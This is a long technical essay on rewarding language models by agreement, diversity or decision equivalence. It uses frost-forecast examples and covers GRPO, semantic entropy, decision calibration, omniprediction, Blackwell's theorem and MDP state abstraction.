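The update kept its direction under random errors, even when nearly a third of the rewards were wrong, but under the length rule it pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The difference between random and systematic errors probably matters for grouping too. Occasional mistakes about whether two answers match may cancel out, but a procedure that always merges hedged and plain answers, or always separates long ones, makes the same kind of mistake on every prompt, as would a decision rule that is wrong for the intended user.

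The complete training runs gave different results despite matching directions at each step. After 20 updates of Qwen3-4B-Base, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and by 26.2 with correct rewards. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but to 84.5% with correct rewards. Errors at successive steps tended slightly to point the same way, so they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would have.

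These findings are compatible with the later collapse that He and colleagues observed. Wilson and colleagues followed a run for 20 updates, while He and colleagues' most stable runs lasted about 1,000. An early update can be nearly as good as one based on correct answers, even if many such updates eventually make the model confident in its mistakes.

### Rewarding difference

Rewarding agreement makes a model's answers more alike, and even training on correct answers often makes it rely on one way of solving each problem. This hurts users who want several ideas or can check many attempts. A second family of methods therefore gives higher rewards to good answers that resemble few others in the group.

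One of them is DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, which *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces. A classifier trained for the purpose judges whether two responses are equivalent in meaning, and the method sorts the group accordingly. The diversity of a response is the share of the other responses that are in different groups. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, give the reward as

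r = quality × (G − n) / (G − 1),

where n is the size of the response's meaning group. In a group of eight, a response with no equivalent keeps its full quality score, while one of five equivalent responses keeps 3/7 of it. Multiplying the two parts prevents an unusual but useless response from getting a high reward.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rewarding the Rare* that DARLING improved both usefulness and novelty in instruction following, creative writing and competition mathematics. Their own method groups solutions by strategy instead of meaning. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong in the same group even if one shows more steps, but a solution that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 belongs in a different group. A larger language model sorts all the attempts at a problem into these groups. The method then calculates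 the usual GRPO advantage from correctness and divides it by n^α, where n is the number of attempts with the same strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the adjustment is.

They measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct and averaged it over values of *k* from 1 to 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were:

| Test | Before this training | Ordinary GRPO | Rewarding rare strategies |
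|---|---|---|---|
| AIME competition mathematics | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Physics competition problems | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Medical case diagnosis | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the average on AIME, as one would expect if it concentrates on fewer strategies. The new method did best on all four tests, though its advantage in medicine was tiny. When the average covered up to 256 attempts, the new method only matched the original model on Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.291.

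### Why the final decision is the wrong group for variety

Grouping by the final decision would remove the differences that these methods are meant to reward. Suppose that six of eight attempts at the quadratic equation are correct, five by the formula and one by factoring. Each correct attempt has an ordinary advantage of 0.58. With α = 1, grouping by strategy leaves the factoring solution at 0.58 and reduces each formula solution to 0.12. A student who only needs to write down the roots would write 2 and 3 after any of the six, so grouping by that decision puts them all in one group and reduces each advantage to 0.10. The factoring solution then gets no more credit than a formula solution.

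DARLING's formula would have a worse problem if it used these groups. If all eight attempts were correct, they would form one group with a diversity of zero, so every reward would be zero and the model would get no more for eight correct solutions than for eight failures.

The problem comes from choosing the final answer as the decision. A teacher deciding which method to show a class would act differently after reading the formula solution than after reading the factoring solution, so grouping solutions by the teacher's decision would produce groups that resemble Hu and colleagues' strategy groups. Methods that reward variety therefore need a decision that depends on the differences they are meant to preserve.

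Albalak and colleagues question whether a model should be rewarded for unusual answers, since training makes those answers more common. They instead trained a separate model to write a short prompt that helps an unchanged model respond creatively. Of 64 responses per prompt, an average of 22.8 were novel, good and distinct from each other. Two methods that trained the responding model directly, one of them DARLING, averaged 16.4 and 7.6.

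### How GRPO distorts rewards for difference

GRPO also weakens rewards for difference, even when answers are grouped correctly. An answer that differs from the others raises their diversity scores as well as its own, which raises the group average that GRPO subtracts. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that a bonus based on differences between pairs of answers keeps only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight in a group of K answers. This fraction is zero for two answers, one third for four and three sevenths for eight.

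For example, when a group has two good answers, both get the same reward, which is high if the answers differ and low if they are copies. Either way, their advantages are zero, so the update can't favour the varied pair. The graded reward for agreement has the same problem, because two answers have equal shares whether or not they match.

A larger bonus can correct the distortion when the group has more than two answers and the bonus is added to the quality score, but it can't fully correct a reward like DARLING's, which multiplies the score by the bonus. Gao and colleagues instead credit each answer with how much its presence changes the group's average reward.

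They tested both versions on GlobalOpinionQA, aiming to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model concentrate on the majority opinion and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. The corrected method lowered the error to 0.08. A disappointing result from a diversity reward may therefore come from GRPO's baseline rather than the rule for grouping answers.

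### Semantic entropy and the learning signal

Some training methods use semantic entropy to weight each question, usually giving less weight to those whose answers vary widely. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* that semantic entropy is a poor guide because it depends only on the sizes of the groups of answers that share a meaning.

Semantic entropy ignores whether the answers have different rewards. The eight forecasts have a semantic entropy of 1.91 bits whatever the true temperature is. Suppose the reward is 1 for the exact temperature and 0 for anything else. If the true temperature is 2 °C, three forecasts get a reward and the model can learn from the contrast. If it is 1 °C, no forecast does, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch the calibration gap. They warn that reducing the weight of high-entropy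 questions can remove the ones where rewards differ most, which are often the most useful for training.

Semantic entropy also treats all disagreements as equally large. Replacing −4 °C with −40 °C would leave it unchanged, and a small slip at the end of a sound argument counts as much as a completely mistaken approach. To measure the size of disagreements, Zhang and colleagues convert each answer into a numerical vector and take the average distance between pairs,

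CD = Σ πᵢ πⱼ Dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of answers i and j,

where Dᵢⱼ is one minus the cosine similarity, limited to between 0 and 1, and each weight π is 1/G. A second measure first groups the answers by entailment and then measures how far the groups are from a common centre. Their training method, GCPO, uses one of these measures to reduce the effect of questions with large disagreements, and combines it with a measure of how much the rewards vary.

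On two sets of reading-comprehension questions, the distance-based measures followed the variability of the updates more closely than semantic entropy did. Zhang and colleagues also report that GCPO consistently improved training compared with entropy-based methods on question answering and mathematics.

Decision entropy would narrow the calibration gap if the reward depended only on the action. When all the answers lead to the same action, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. When there are two actions and exactly one is right, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that lead to the first action. This variance rises and falls with decision entropy, so the two would rank questions identically. With more actions, the rankings can differ, because answers spread over three equally bad actions have high decision entropy but equal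 rewards. These results follow from the definitions, and GCPO itself doesn't use decision entropy.

### Training on a user's decision

The advantages calculated for the gardener and the road service are also worked examples, not results from trained models. The survey of self-generated rewards by He and colleagues lists votes on final answers, shares of meaning groups and several measures of confidence, but no reward that groups answers by what a user would do next. The survey covers tasks with checkable answers, so such rewards may have been used in training on other tasks. Votes on final answers are the closest published case, and they suit a user who only has to report the answer.

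If the consequences of each action are known, a reward can use them directly, without a vote. Suppose again that covering the plants means a loss of 5 and frost on uncovered plants means a loss of 100, and that five of eight forecasts lead the gardener to cover them. On a night with frost, those five answers get a reward of −5 and the other three get −100. On a mild night, the five get −5 and the three get 0. Compared with the better action, leaving the plants uncovered on the frosty night loses 95 and covering them on the mild night loses 5, so the first mistake is 19 times as bad.

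GRPO's standard formula removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. On the frosty night the advantages are +0.77 for covering and −1.29 for not covering, and on the mild night they are −0.77 and +1.29, so both nights affect the model equally strongly. Some versions of GRPO, including the one DARLING uses, subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. These versions would preserve the ratio of 19 to 1, but they would let a few high-stakes prompts dominate each update.

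Such a reward could also teach the model to give inaccurate forecasts. With a 10% chance of frost, training would favour forecasting frost, as minimum Bayes risk decoding did with the same losses. Rewarding the model for accurate probabilities would avoid this.

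## Whose decisions define the groups

Grouping answers by decision requires specifying a decision-maker, as the frost example did. A real system has little information about the people it answers, and others may act on the answer or be affected by it. The decision rule could come from the person asking, a typical user, an expert acting for the asker, people who are affected by the answer but never see it, the developer or a regulator, or a language model that simulates any of these.

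### The candidates

The person asking is the natural choice, since that person will usually act on the answer. A rule based on what askers actually do includes their mistakes, so it separates "−1 °C" from "30 °F" for a gardener who overlooks the F. It also includes reactions unrelated to accuracy. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), users tended to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. A short and a long version of the same forecast could therefore lead to different actions. Using the asker's decisions is difficult, though, because the system rarely has information about the asker's utilities or available actions.

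Researchers can estimate a typical user's rule from surveys or experiments, but that rule may suit nobody. The gardener acts at 0 °C or below and the road service at 2 °C or below, so a user halfway between them acts at 1 °C or below. That rule separates 1 °C from 2 °C, a distinction neither of them needs, and merges −1 °C with 1 °C, which the gardener must keep apart. Using the majority's choice can also suit many users poorly. In McNeil and colleagues' lung-cancer experiment, most people preferred surgery whichever description they read, so the two descriptions would count as equivalent, although the wording apparently changed many other people's choices.

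An expert acting for the asker converts units correctly and knows that survivors and deaths add up to 100. Grouping answers by the expert's decisions helps in judging whether they contain the right information, but it hides problems that a less careful reader would have. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, distinguishes between evaluating such a reader's choices by the reader's own beliefs and by the correct ones. Suppose an action gains 20 if an event happens and loses 30 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the event's probability is above 60%. The evidence supports a probability of 9/16, or about 56%, but someone who overreacts to it arrives at 5/8 and acts. By that person's own beliefs, the action has an expected gain of 1.25. By the correct beliefs, it has an expected loss of about 1.9. Whitmeyer calls using the correct beliefs paternalistic, and an expert's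 grouping is paternalistic in the same sense.

Drivers never see the forecast that the road service receives, so they do nothing in response to it, and a rule based on their decisions would put every answer in one group. If the forecast affects them only through whether the road is gritted, they never need finer groups than the road service does. Their interests still affect which rule the road service should follow. A service that counted only the price of grit might wait for a forecast of 0 °C before gritting, while one that also counted accidents might start at 3 °C. The actions are those of whoever acts on the answer, but the utilities can include everyone affected.

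Developers and regulators decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model. They often write down their rules, so other researchers can reproduce the groups. But a regulator who only asks whether a forecast could endanger someone may have no reason to put −1 °C and 1 °C in different groups. A company may also care about complaints and legal liability, which matter little to the gardener.

A language model can simulate any of these people at little expense and apply thousands of decision rules to the same answers. Band and colleagues did something similar in training their model, using questions from existing question-answering datasets in place of those users would later face, and surrogate forecasts in place of people's. They define calibration relative to a particular reader, so a text calibrated for the surrogate may not be calibrated for a person.

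A simulated user may not follow a stable rule. In Pochampally's tests, some models' decisions depended heavily on the format of the question. In *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus*, Dixon (2026) found that a model's raw probabilities failed a preset test of whether they stayed stable when the prompt changed but the information didn't. They passed the stability tests only after being calibrated separately for each prompt. If the same model writes the answers and simulates the reader, it may also make the same mistakes in both roles.

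### Several decision-makers at once

Suppose n people receive the same answers, and person i follows the decision rule δᵢ. Two answers s and s′ are equivalent for all of them if δᵢ(s) = δᵢ(s′) for every i. This is the same as applying one decision rule that maps s to the list of actions (δ₁(s), …, δₙ(s)), so it is an equivalence relation and partitions the answers.

This shared partition is finer than each person's own, because each person would act the same way on any two answers in the same shared group. It is also the coarsest such partition. If another partition is finer than everyone's, each person would act the same way on any two answers in one of its groups, so each of its groups lies inside a shared group.

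For the gardener who believes each forecast and the road service, the ten answers form three groups:

| Answers | Samples | Gardener | Road service |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 °C, −2 °C, −1 °C | 6 | cover | grit |
| 1 °C, 2 °C | 3 | leave uncovered | grit |
| 5 °C | 1 | leave uncovered | no grit |

Two people with two actions each could need four groups, but here they need only three, because no temperature calls for covering the plants and leaving the road ungritted. The shared partition has an entropy of 1.30 bits. In general, the entropy of a shared partition is at least the highest individual entropy (0.97 bits here) and at most the sum of the individual entropies (1.44 bits here). It is less than the sum in this case because knowing what the gardener does helps predict what the road service does.

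Including another decision-maker adds a condition that two answers must meet to count as the same. This can separate answers that matched before, but it can't make answers match that didn't. Adding people from earlier examples one at a time shows the effect:

| Decision-makers included | Samples in each group | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener who believes each forecast | 6, 4 | 0.97 |
| Also the road service | 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 |
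| Also the gardener whose fleece protects down to −3 °C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1.85 |
| Also the gardener who weighs forecasts as evidence | 2, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.12 |
| Also the gardener in July | 2, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.12 |
| Grouping by meaning, for comparison | 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 2.45 |

With four kinds of user, only −2 °C and −1 °C are still in the same group. The July gardener doesn't affect the grouping, because someone who never covers the plants has no reason to separate any answers.

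*Inference Equivalence and Quotient Coding* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) proves a parallel result for images consistent with several physical situations. It treats two sets of possible situations as equivalent if both support the same conclusions from a fixed list, and shows that adding conclusions to the list can split groups but never merge them. On 1,962 test images, an automatic method produced 1,913 different sets. A list of seven yes-or-no conclusions sorted these into 36 groups, out of a possible 128. A shared grouping based on a short list of decisions can therefore be much coarser than a full description.

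### Serving every decision problem

If the list included every possible decision problem, almost any difference in belief would change someone's decision. Suppose one answer leads a rational reader to put the chance of frost at 20%, and another leads to 10%. If a precaution costs this reader 15 and unprotected frost costs 100, the reader should take the precaution only when the chance of frost is above 15%, and so would act after the first answer but not the second. Similar examples exist for any event and any two different probabilities, so only answers that produce equal beliefs would be grouped together.

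Readers may also start with different beliefs. Proportional probabilities were enough to merge two of Marschak's observations. Dixon proves that they are also necessary if each reader who has ruled nothing out is to reach the same beliefs from either answer. For example, if two answers are each three times as likely on frosty nights as on mild ones, a Bayesian reader who knows this will respond to both in the same way.

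Statisticians usually compare whole sources of information rather than single answers. They call anything that produces signals with known probabilities in each state of the world an *experiment*, so a model's forecasts are an experiment about the weather. One experiment is more informative than another if every decision-maker can do at least as well with it, whatever their actions and utilities. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that this holds whenever someone who sees the first experiment's signal can reproduce the second by adding random noise, without knowing the state. He proved the converse only for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a further restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

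The full theorem, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states it, makes three conditions equivalent:

- every decision-maker can do at least as well with the first experiment as with the second;
- adding noise to the first experiment's signal can reproduce the second;
- the first experiment leaves expected uncertainty at least as low as the second does, under every concave measure of uncertainty.

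The last condition covers Shannon entropy and every Bayes risk.

QuantEcon's numerical example can describe two frost forecasters. The first says "frost", "near zero" or "no frost", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on frosty nights and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on mild ones. The second says only "frost" or "no frost" and is right 75% of the time. Anyone who hears the first can imitate the second by tossing a coin whenever the forecast is "near zero", which gives the right answer with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Nobody can imitate the first using only the second. If frost and no frost are equally likely beforehand, "frost" from the first forecaster raises the probability of frost to 86%, while the second can raise it only to 75%, and adding noise to the second's forecasts can't move the probability further from 50%.

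Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked, because each is better than the other for some decisions. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that two experiments need not have a least informative experiment that is at least as informative as both, whereas any two partitions have a unique coarsest partition that is finer than both.

Two experiments are equally useful for every decision if the results of each can be simulated by adding noise to the results of the other. Equivalently, they produce the same distribution of beliefs in a Bayesian reader. In simple cases, this kind of equivalence resembles shared meaning. A model that randomly writes "two degrees below zero" instead of "−2 °C" is exactly as useful to every rational reader as one that always writes "−2 °C", and most differences in meaning matter to some possible decision.

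But the theorem concerns what a signal is evidence for, which can differ from what it means. A forecaster who always says the opposite of the truth is as informative as one who always tells the truth, if the reader knows this. If a model predicts frost and chooses between "−1 °C" and "−2 °C" by coin toss, the two answers have different meanings but provide the same evidence. If a model is usually right when it outputs "it will freeze" and usually wrong when it outputs "sub-zero tonight", the two answers should lead to different beliefs even though they mean the same thing.

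Two answers that lead to the same beliefs now may also lead to different beliefs when new information arrives. In an example from Dixon, two market reports lead to the same probabilities for three states of the market, one because inflation is falling and the other because company earnings are improving. News that inflation has unexpectedly risen may change the first assessment much more than the second, so an investor who acts after the news needs to distinguish between the reports.

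Real readers are a larger problem, because Blackwell's ranking assumes that everyone updates by Bayes' theorem. Whitmeyer considers someone who moves only halfway from the initial belief to the correct one. The action is the earlier one, with a gain of 20 or a loss of 30, and the event has an initial probability of 1/2. A detailed source produces correct probabilities of 0, 5/8 and 7/8, each a third of the time. A coarser source merges the last two signals into one with a correct probability of 3/4:

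| | Detailed source | Coarser source |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, rational reader | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Expected gain, reader who underreacts | 4.6 | 5.0 |

With the detailed source, the underreacting reader moves only to 9/16 when the correct probability is 5/8, and misses a worthwhile opportunity. With the merged signal, the same reader moves to 5/8, which is enough to act. Extra detail can therefore hurt a real reader, though not a rational one, even if the reader doesn't misread units or put too much trust in a confident tone.

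Dixon suggests treating texts as equivalent only when a fixed procedure can recover the same structured record from each, including its values, units and sources. By this test, "Temperature 39 °C; oxygen falling" is equivalent to the same text with its clauses reversed. The test is deliberately stricter than ordinary paraphrase, but it doesn't measure how a hurried nurse would read the two versions.

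### Predictions for unknown users

A model that outputs probabilities can leave the choice of action to each user. True probabilities would serve everyone, because each user could calculate the best action from them. Real predictions contain errors, and an error that is harmless to one user can mislead another. Three lines of work ask how good predictions must be to serve people whose losses the forecaster doesn't know:

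| Property | Losses covered | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration | All losses over at most K actions | Correct estimates of their average loss, and no benefit from switching to another covered user's rule |
| Omniprediction | A chosen class, originally convex losses that change gradually | An average loss close to that of the best rule in a comparison class |
| U-calibration | All bounded losses | Over many rounds, little regret compared with always using the event's overall frequency |

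Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced decision calibration on the principle that differences between predictions matter only if they could lead to different decisions. Let p̂ be the predicted probabilities, Y the true outcome, Ŷ an outcome drawn from p̂, and δ a decision rule. The predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of losses if

E[L(δ(p̂), Ŷ)] = E[L(δ(p̂), Y)]

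for every loss L in the set and every rule δ that is optimal for some loss in the set. The left side is the average loss a user would calculate from the predictions, and the right side is the average loss the user really suffers.

Suppose a model puts the chance of frost at 20% on half of all nights and at 60% on the rest, while the true frequencies are 30% and 50%. A gardener who covers the plants whenever the predicted chance is above 5% covers them every night. The average prediction and the true frequency are both 40%, so the errors cancel. Another user can pay 55 to prevent a loss of 100. This user pays on the 60% nights, when the expected loss is really only 50. The predictions are good enough if the gardener is the only user, but not if they must serve both.

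Calibrating for every possible loss requires the predicted probabilities to be right for every distinct prediction, which takes an impractical amount of data when there are many possible outcomes. Limiting users to K actions makes this manageable because the number of examples needed then grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for any one user, the predictions can be reduced to at most K different ones without changing that user's actions. This reduction groups probabilities, rather than texts, by decision. In the example, the gardener could receive "40%" every night.

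Confidence calibration, a more common standard that concerns only a system's top answer, is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept an answer or say "I don't know", with a fixed loss for not knowing. Those two options fit a quiz contestant better than a doctor choosing among treatments.

In a test on images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, a hospital chose between treating and not treating. Its actual loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the original predictions, but the two almost matched after recalibration. Zhao and colleagues also tried 500 randomly generated losses with three actions, and the gap between calculated and actual loss narrowed within about five steps. The benefit was smaller with 1,000 image categories. Zhao and colleagues warn that the company's guarantee to the clinic holds on average over patients, and that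 the clinic can't pass it on to each patient. The guarantee therefore gives little protection to people who never see the prediction. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) adds that decision calibration can be computationally intractable even with two actions, so there may be no fast method even when there is enough data.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, promise each user a low loss relative to a set C of comparison rules, such as simple formulas based on a patient's age and symptoms. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for a class of losses if every loss L in the class has a conversion k, from predictions to actions, such that

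E[L(k(f(x)), y)] ≤ min E[L(c(x), y)] + ε,

where x is what the predictor knows about the case, y is the outcome, the minimum is over the rules c in C, and ε is a small error. The conversion needs no further data. One prediction of heart disease could then serve both a doctor considering daily aspirin and one considering cardiac catheterisation, a procedure with very different risks. The guarantee is only as strong as the comparison rules, since matching the best of a poor set isn't worth much.

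Gopalan and colleagues obtain omnipredictors from *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. Multicalibration can extend the guarantee to each subgroup, even when each has a different loss. This protects affected minorities better than a guarantee that holds only on average over all patients. But the result can fail for non-convex losses.

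Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, drop the comparison rules and protect every user with a bounded utility. They show that training a forecaster to do well on one scoring rule isn't enough. Suppose frost comes on 17 of 100 nights, covering the plants costs 5 and unprotected frost costs 100. One forecaster says 17% every night. Another says 4% on 90 nights, 8 of which have frost, and 90% on 10 nights, 9 of which have frost:

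| | Always 17% | Varying forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.141 | 0.084 |
| Nights with plants covered | 100 | 10 |
| Gardener's total loss | 500 | 850 |

The varying forecast has a much lower squared error but leaves the gardener worse off by 350, because 4% falls just below the gardener's 5% threshold. If the forecast on those 90 nights had been 9%, close to the true frequency, the gardener would have covered the plants every night.

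U-calibration error is the largest such regret over all bounded proper scoring rules (scores that a forecaster optimises by stating honest probabilities). Every user has small regret per round if and only if this error is small per round. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose expected error over T rounds grows no faster than √T, whereas ordinary calibration error must grow faster in the worst case. For yes-or-no events, checking only the users who choose between two actions gives the maximum to within a factor of 2. With more than two outcomes, the method's guarantee is slightly weaker, and no similarly short list of users is known to be enough. Forecasts that are well calibrated for each outcome separately can still cause some users large regret.

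Later work has made these guarantees easier to achieve and extended them to more cases. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) pursues omniprediction directly, without requiring the stronger condition of multicalibration. But the most data-efficient general methods made predictions partly at random, so two identical patients could get different predictions. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, remove the randomness with almost no extra data. Halving the error ε takes roughly four times as many examples with their method, whereas the data requirement of an earlier non-random method included a term that grew about a thousandfold. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends efficient online omniprediction to more than two outcomes. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026)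 gives a guarantee for all bounded proper losses under smooth calibration, a condition that tiny changes in the predictions barely affect.

All these results assume a fixed list of outcomes and users who respond optimally to the stated probabilities. With a free-text answer, readers must first interpret the text, and those who trust a long answer too much can lose the benefit of good calibration.

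### Averaging, protecting the worst-off user, or asking

The shared partition treats a difference that matters to one user in a thousand like a difference that matters to everyone. Averaging each user's score avoids this, and a score for the worst-off user lies between the two. For the ten frost forecasts, with the gardener and the road service given equal weight, the results are:

| Method | Share of pairs that agree | Entropy (bits) |
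|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Worst-off user (the gardener) | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Shared partition | 0.40 | 1.30 |

The shared partition gives the least favourable result because a pair of answers must match for both users at once.

Answers have to be grouped separately for each user before averaging across users. Suppose instead that two answers count as the same if they lead at least half the users to the same action. If one user is deciding whether to grit and the other whether to cover plants, −1 °C matches 1 °C because both lead to gritting, and 1 °C matches 5 °C because both leave the plants uncovered. But −1 °C doesn't match 5 °C, because each user would act differently on the two answers. The relation isn't transitive, so it can't divide the answers into groups.

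The average loss also depends on how users are weighted. If each user counts once, a thousand gardeners outweigh the road service, whose mistakes can kill people. Weighting users by what is at stake requires a common scale for frozen plants and road accidents. Average loss is still a reasonable guide when one choice has to serve everybody, such as whether to pay for a better forecast.

We can protect the worst-off user without estimating how common each kind of user is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* mentions a related alternative to expected loss, minimax, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case risk. U-calibration applies a worst-case standard across users. It also limits every utility to the same range, so someone who might lose a few plants counts as much as someone who might lose a patient. A more selective list of users avoids this, but someone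 has to decide which users to include.

Asking the user is simpler when the user is present and knows what the answer is for. The gardener doesn't have to describe any utilities, because "Will it go below zero?" fixes the groups. The shared partition can show when asking the user is unnecessary. If all ten forecasts were between −9 °C and −4 °C, the gardener would take the same action on every one, and so would the road service, so it wouldn't matter which of them was asking. It does matter with the original ten forecasts, because nine lead the road service to the same action but only six do so for the gardener.

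The user may not yet know what the forecast will be used for, or may describe the decision wrongly. The drivers aren't there to ask. When a forecast is published on a website, nobody can question all the readers, so the publisher has to choose which users to include and how much weight to give each.

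## What goes wrong when the decision is misspecified

A system that groups answers by decision can model the wrong user, omit one of the user's options, mispredict what people do with an answer, or account for only the immediate decision when the answer will also affect later ones. These mistakes can hide disagreement that matters, sometimes without changing the reported entropy.

### The wrong user or threshold

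The eight forecasts in the reward example (three of 2 °C, two each of −1 °C and −2 °C, and one of −4 °C) all lead the road service to the same action, so its decision entropy is zero. The same forecasts split five to three on the gardener's decision, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits. A gardener who received the road service's figure would wrongly conclude that the forecasts agreed about the plants. The opposite mistake would probably do less harm, since the road service would only make some unnecessary checks.

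A wrong threshold can be harder to notice. Suppose the system assumes that the gardener has hardy plants and covers them only at −1.5 °C or below:

| Rule | Forecasts that lead to covering | Forecasts that lead to leaving uncovered | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener's real threshold, 0 °C | 5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Assumed threshold, −1.5 °C | 3 | 5 | 0.95 |

The entropy is the same, but most answers now fall in the other class. A majority-vote reward would favour −1 °C and 2 °C equally, although the gardener acts differently on them.

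Someone who knew both decision rules could measure the error with the chain rule for entropy. Within the assumed groups, the gardener's real decisions still have an average entropy of 0.61 bits. It would be zero if the groups were right. The system has only the assumed rule, so it can't calculate this entropy without information from the gardener. But some wrong thresholds are harmless. Assuming 1.5 °C instead of 0 °C would leave the groups unchanged because none of the forecasts falls between the two.

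### A missing action

Suppose the gardener can also check the temperature again at midnight. The check is reliable, leaves enough time to cover the plants and adds a loss of 1. Covering the plants causes a loss of 5 and frost on uncovered plants a loss of 40. If the chance of frost is p, the expected loss is 5 for covering the plants now, 40p for leaving them uncovered, and 1 + 5p for checking, because after a check the gardener covers them only if frost is coming. For a gardener who weighs the forecasts as evidence, the expected losses might be:

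| Forecast | Samples | Chance of frost | Cover now | Leave uncovered | Check at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 °C | 1 | 98% | 5 | 39.2 | 5.9 |
| −2 °C | 2 | 90% | 5 | 36 | 5.5 |
| −1 °C | 2 | 70% | 5 | 28 | 4.5 |
| 2 °C | 3 | 10% | 5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Without the midnight check as an option, the gardener covers the plants after any forecast below zero and leaves them uncovered after 2 °C. With it, the gardener still covers them after −4 °C and −2 °C, but checks again after −1 °C and 2 °C. Adding the check therefore puts −2 °C and −1 °C in different groups and −1 °C and 2 °C in the same group. Adding an action can merge groups as well as split them, whereas adding a decision-maker to a shared partition can only split them. The entropy is again 0.95 bits with or without the check, so it can't be used to detect the missing action.

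Software has a similar option if it can pass a question to a person. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) tested a rule that compares only the part of an answer that the next program will use. The software acts on a model's answer if it matches both the model's answer to a reworded prompt and a second model's answer. Otherwise a person reviews the question. Across eight models and 6,000 questions, 23.6% of the models' answers were wrong. The software acted on 70.1% of the answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong. The rule sent 84% of the errors to a person, which required reviewing about 30% of all answers.

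### When people don't act as predicted

A system can have the right list of options for the user and still be wrong about which one the user will choose. For example, a designer might expect people to look something up when the system marks part of an answer as doubtful. The system would then put answers with a doubtful part in a "look it up" group and the rest in an "accept" group.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how people respond to such marks. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding whether to accept it.

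People who saw a score for each step checked less than people who saw no scores. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The exact size of the drop in link use is unclear because the paper's separate estimates for right and wrong answers (12% and 20%) are both below its overall estimate of 32%.

The remaining searches were better targeted. People who saw scores for each step searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Those who saw no scores didn't search significantly more often when the model was wrong. Some people may have used the scores to decide which answers to check.

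Scores for individual words, by contrast, raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%.

The results can't be attributed to level of detail alone. Scores for steps appeared in an interactive diagram of arguments for and against the answer, while scores for words appeared as red highlighting, and Villavicencio and colleagues calculated the two sets of scores differently. Still, the results show that the same text can lead to different actions depending on how a system displays it. A decision rule estimated from plain text may therefore fail when a designer adds uncertainty marks. Even without marks, people opened a link on only about half the questions, so a rule that assigns one action to each answer misses much of the variation in what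 people do.

### Answers that affect later decisions

Grouping by tonight's decision can also discard information that someone needs for another decision. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem in *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. State abstraction merges states to give the agent a smaller problem to solve. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five rules for merging states.

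Three of those rules are close to the relations between answers defined earlier. They use the value of an action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally, with later rewards usually counting for less. The strictest of the three merges two states only if every action has the same value in both, which corresponds to payoff equivalence. A looser rule requires the same best action with the same value, but lets the values of other actions differ. The loosest requires only the same best action, like decision equivalence.

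Walsh, Li and Littman restate what the 2006 paper proved in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The best plan for the smaller problem is also optimal in the original one if merged states share both their best action and its value, but it may not be if they share only the best action.

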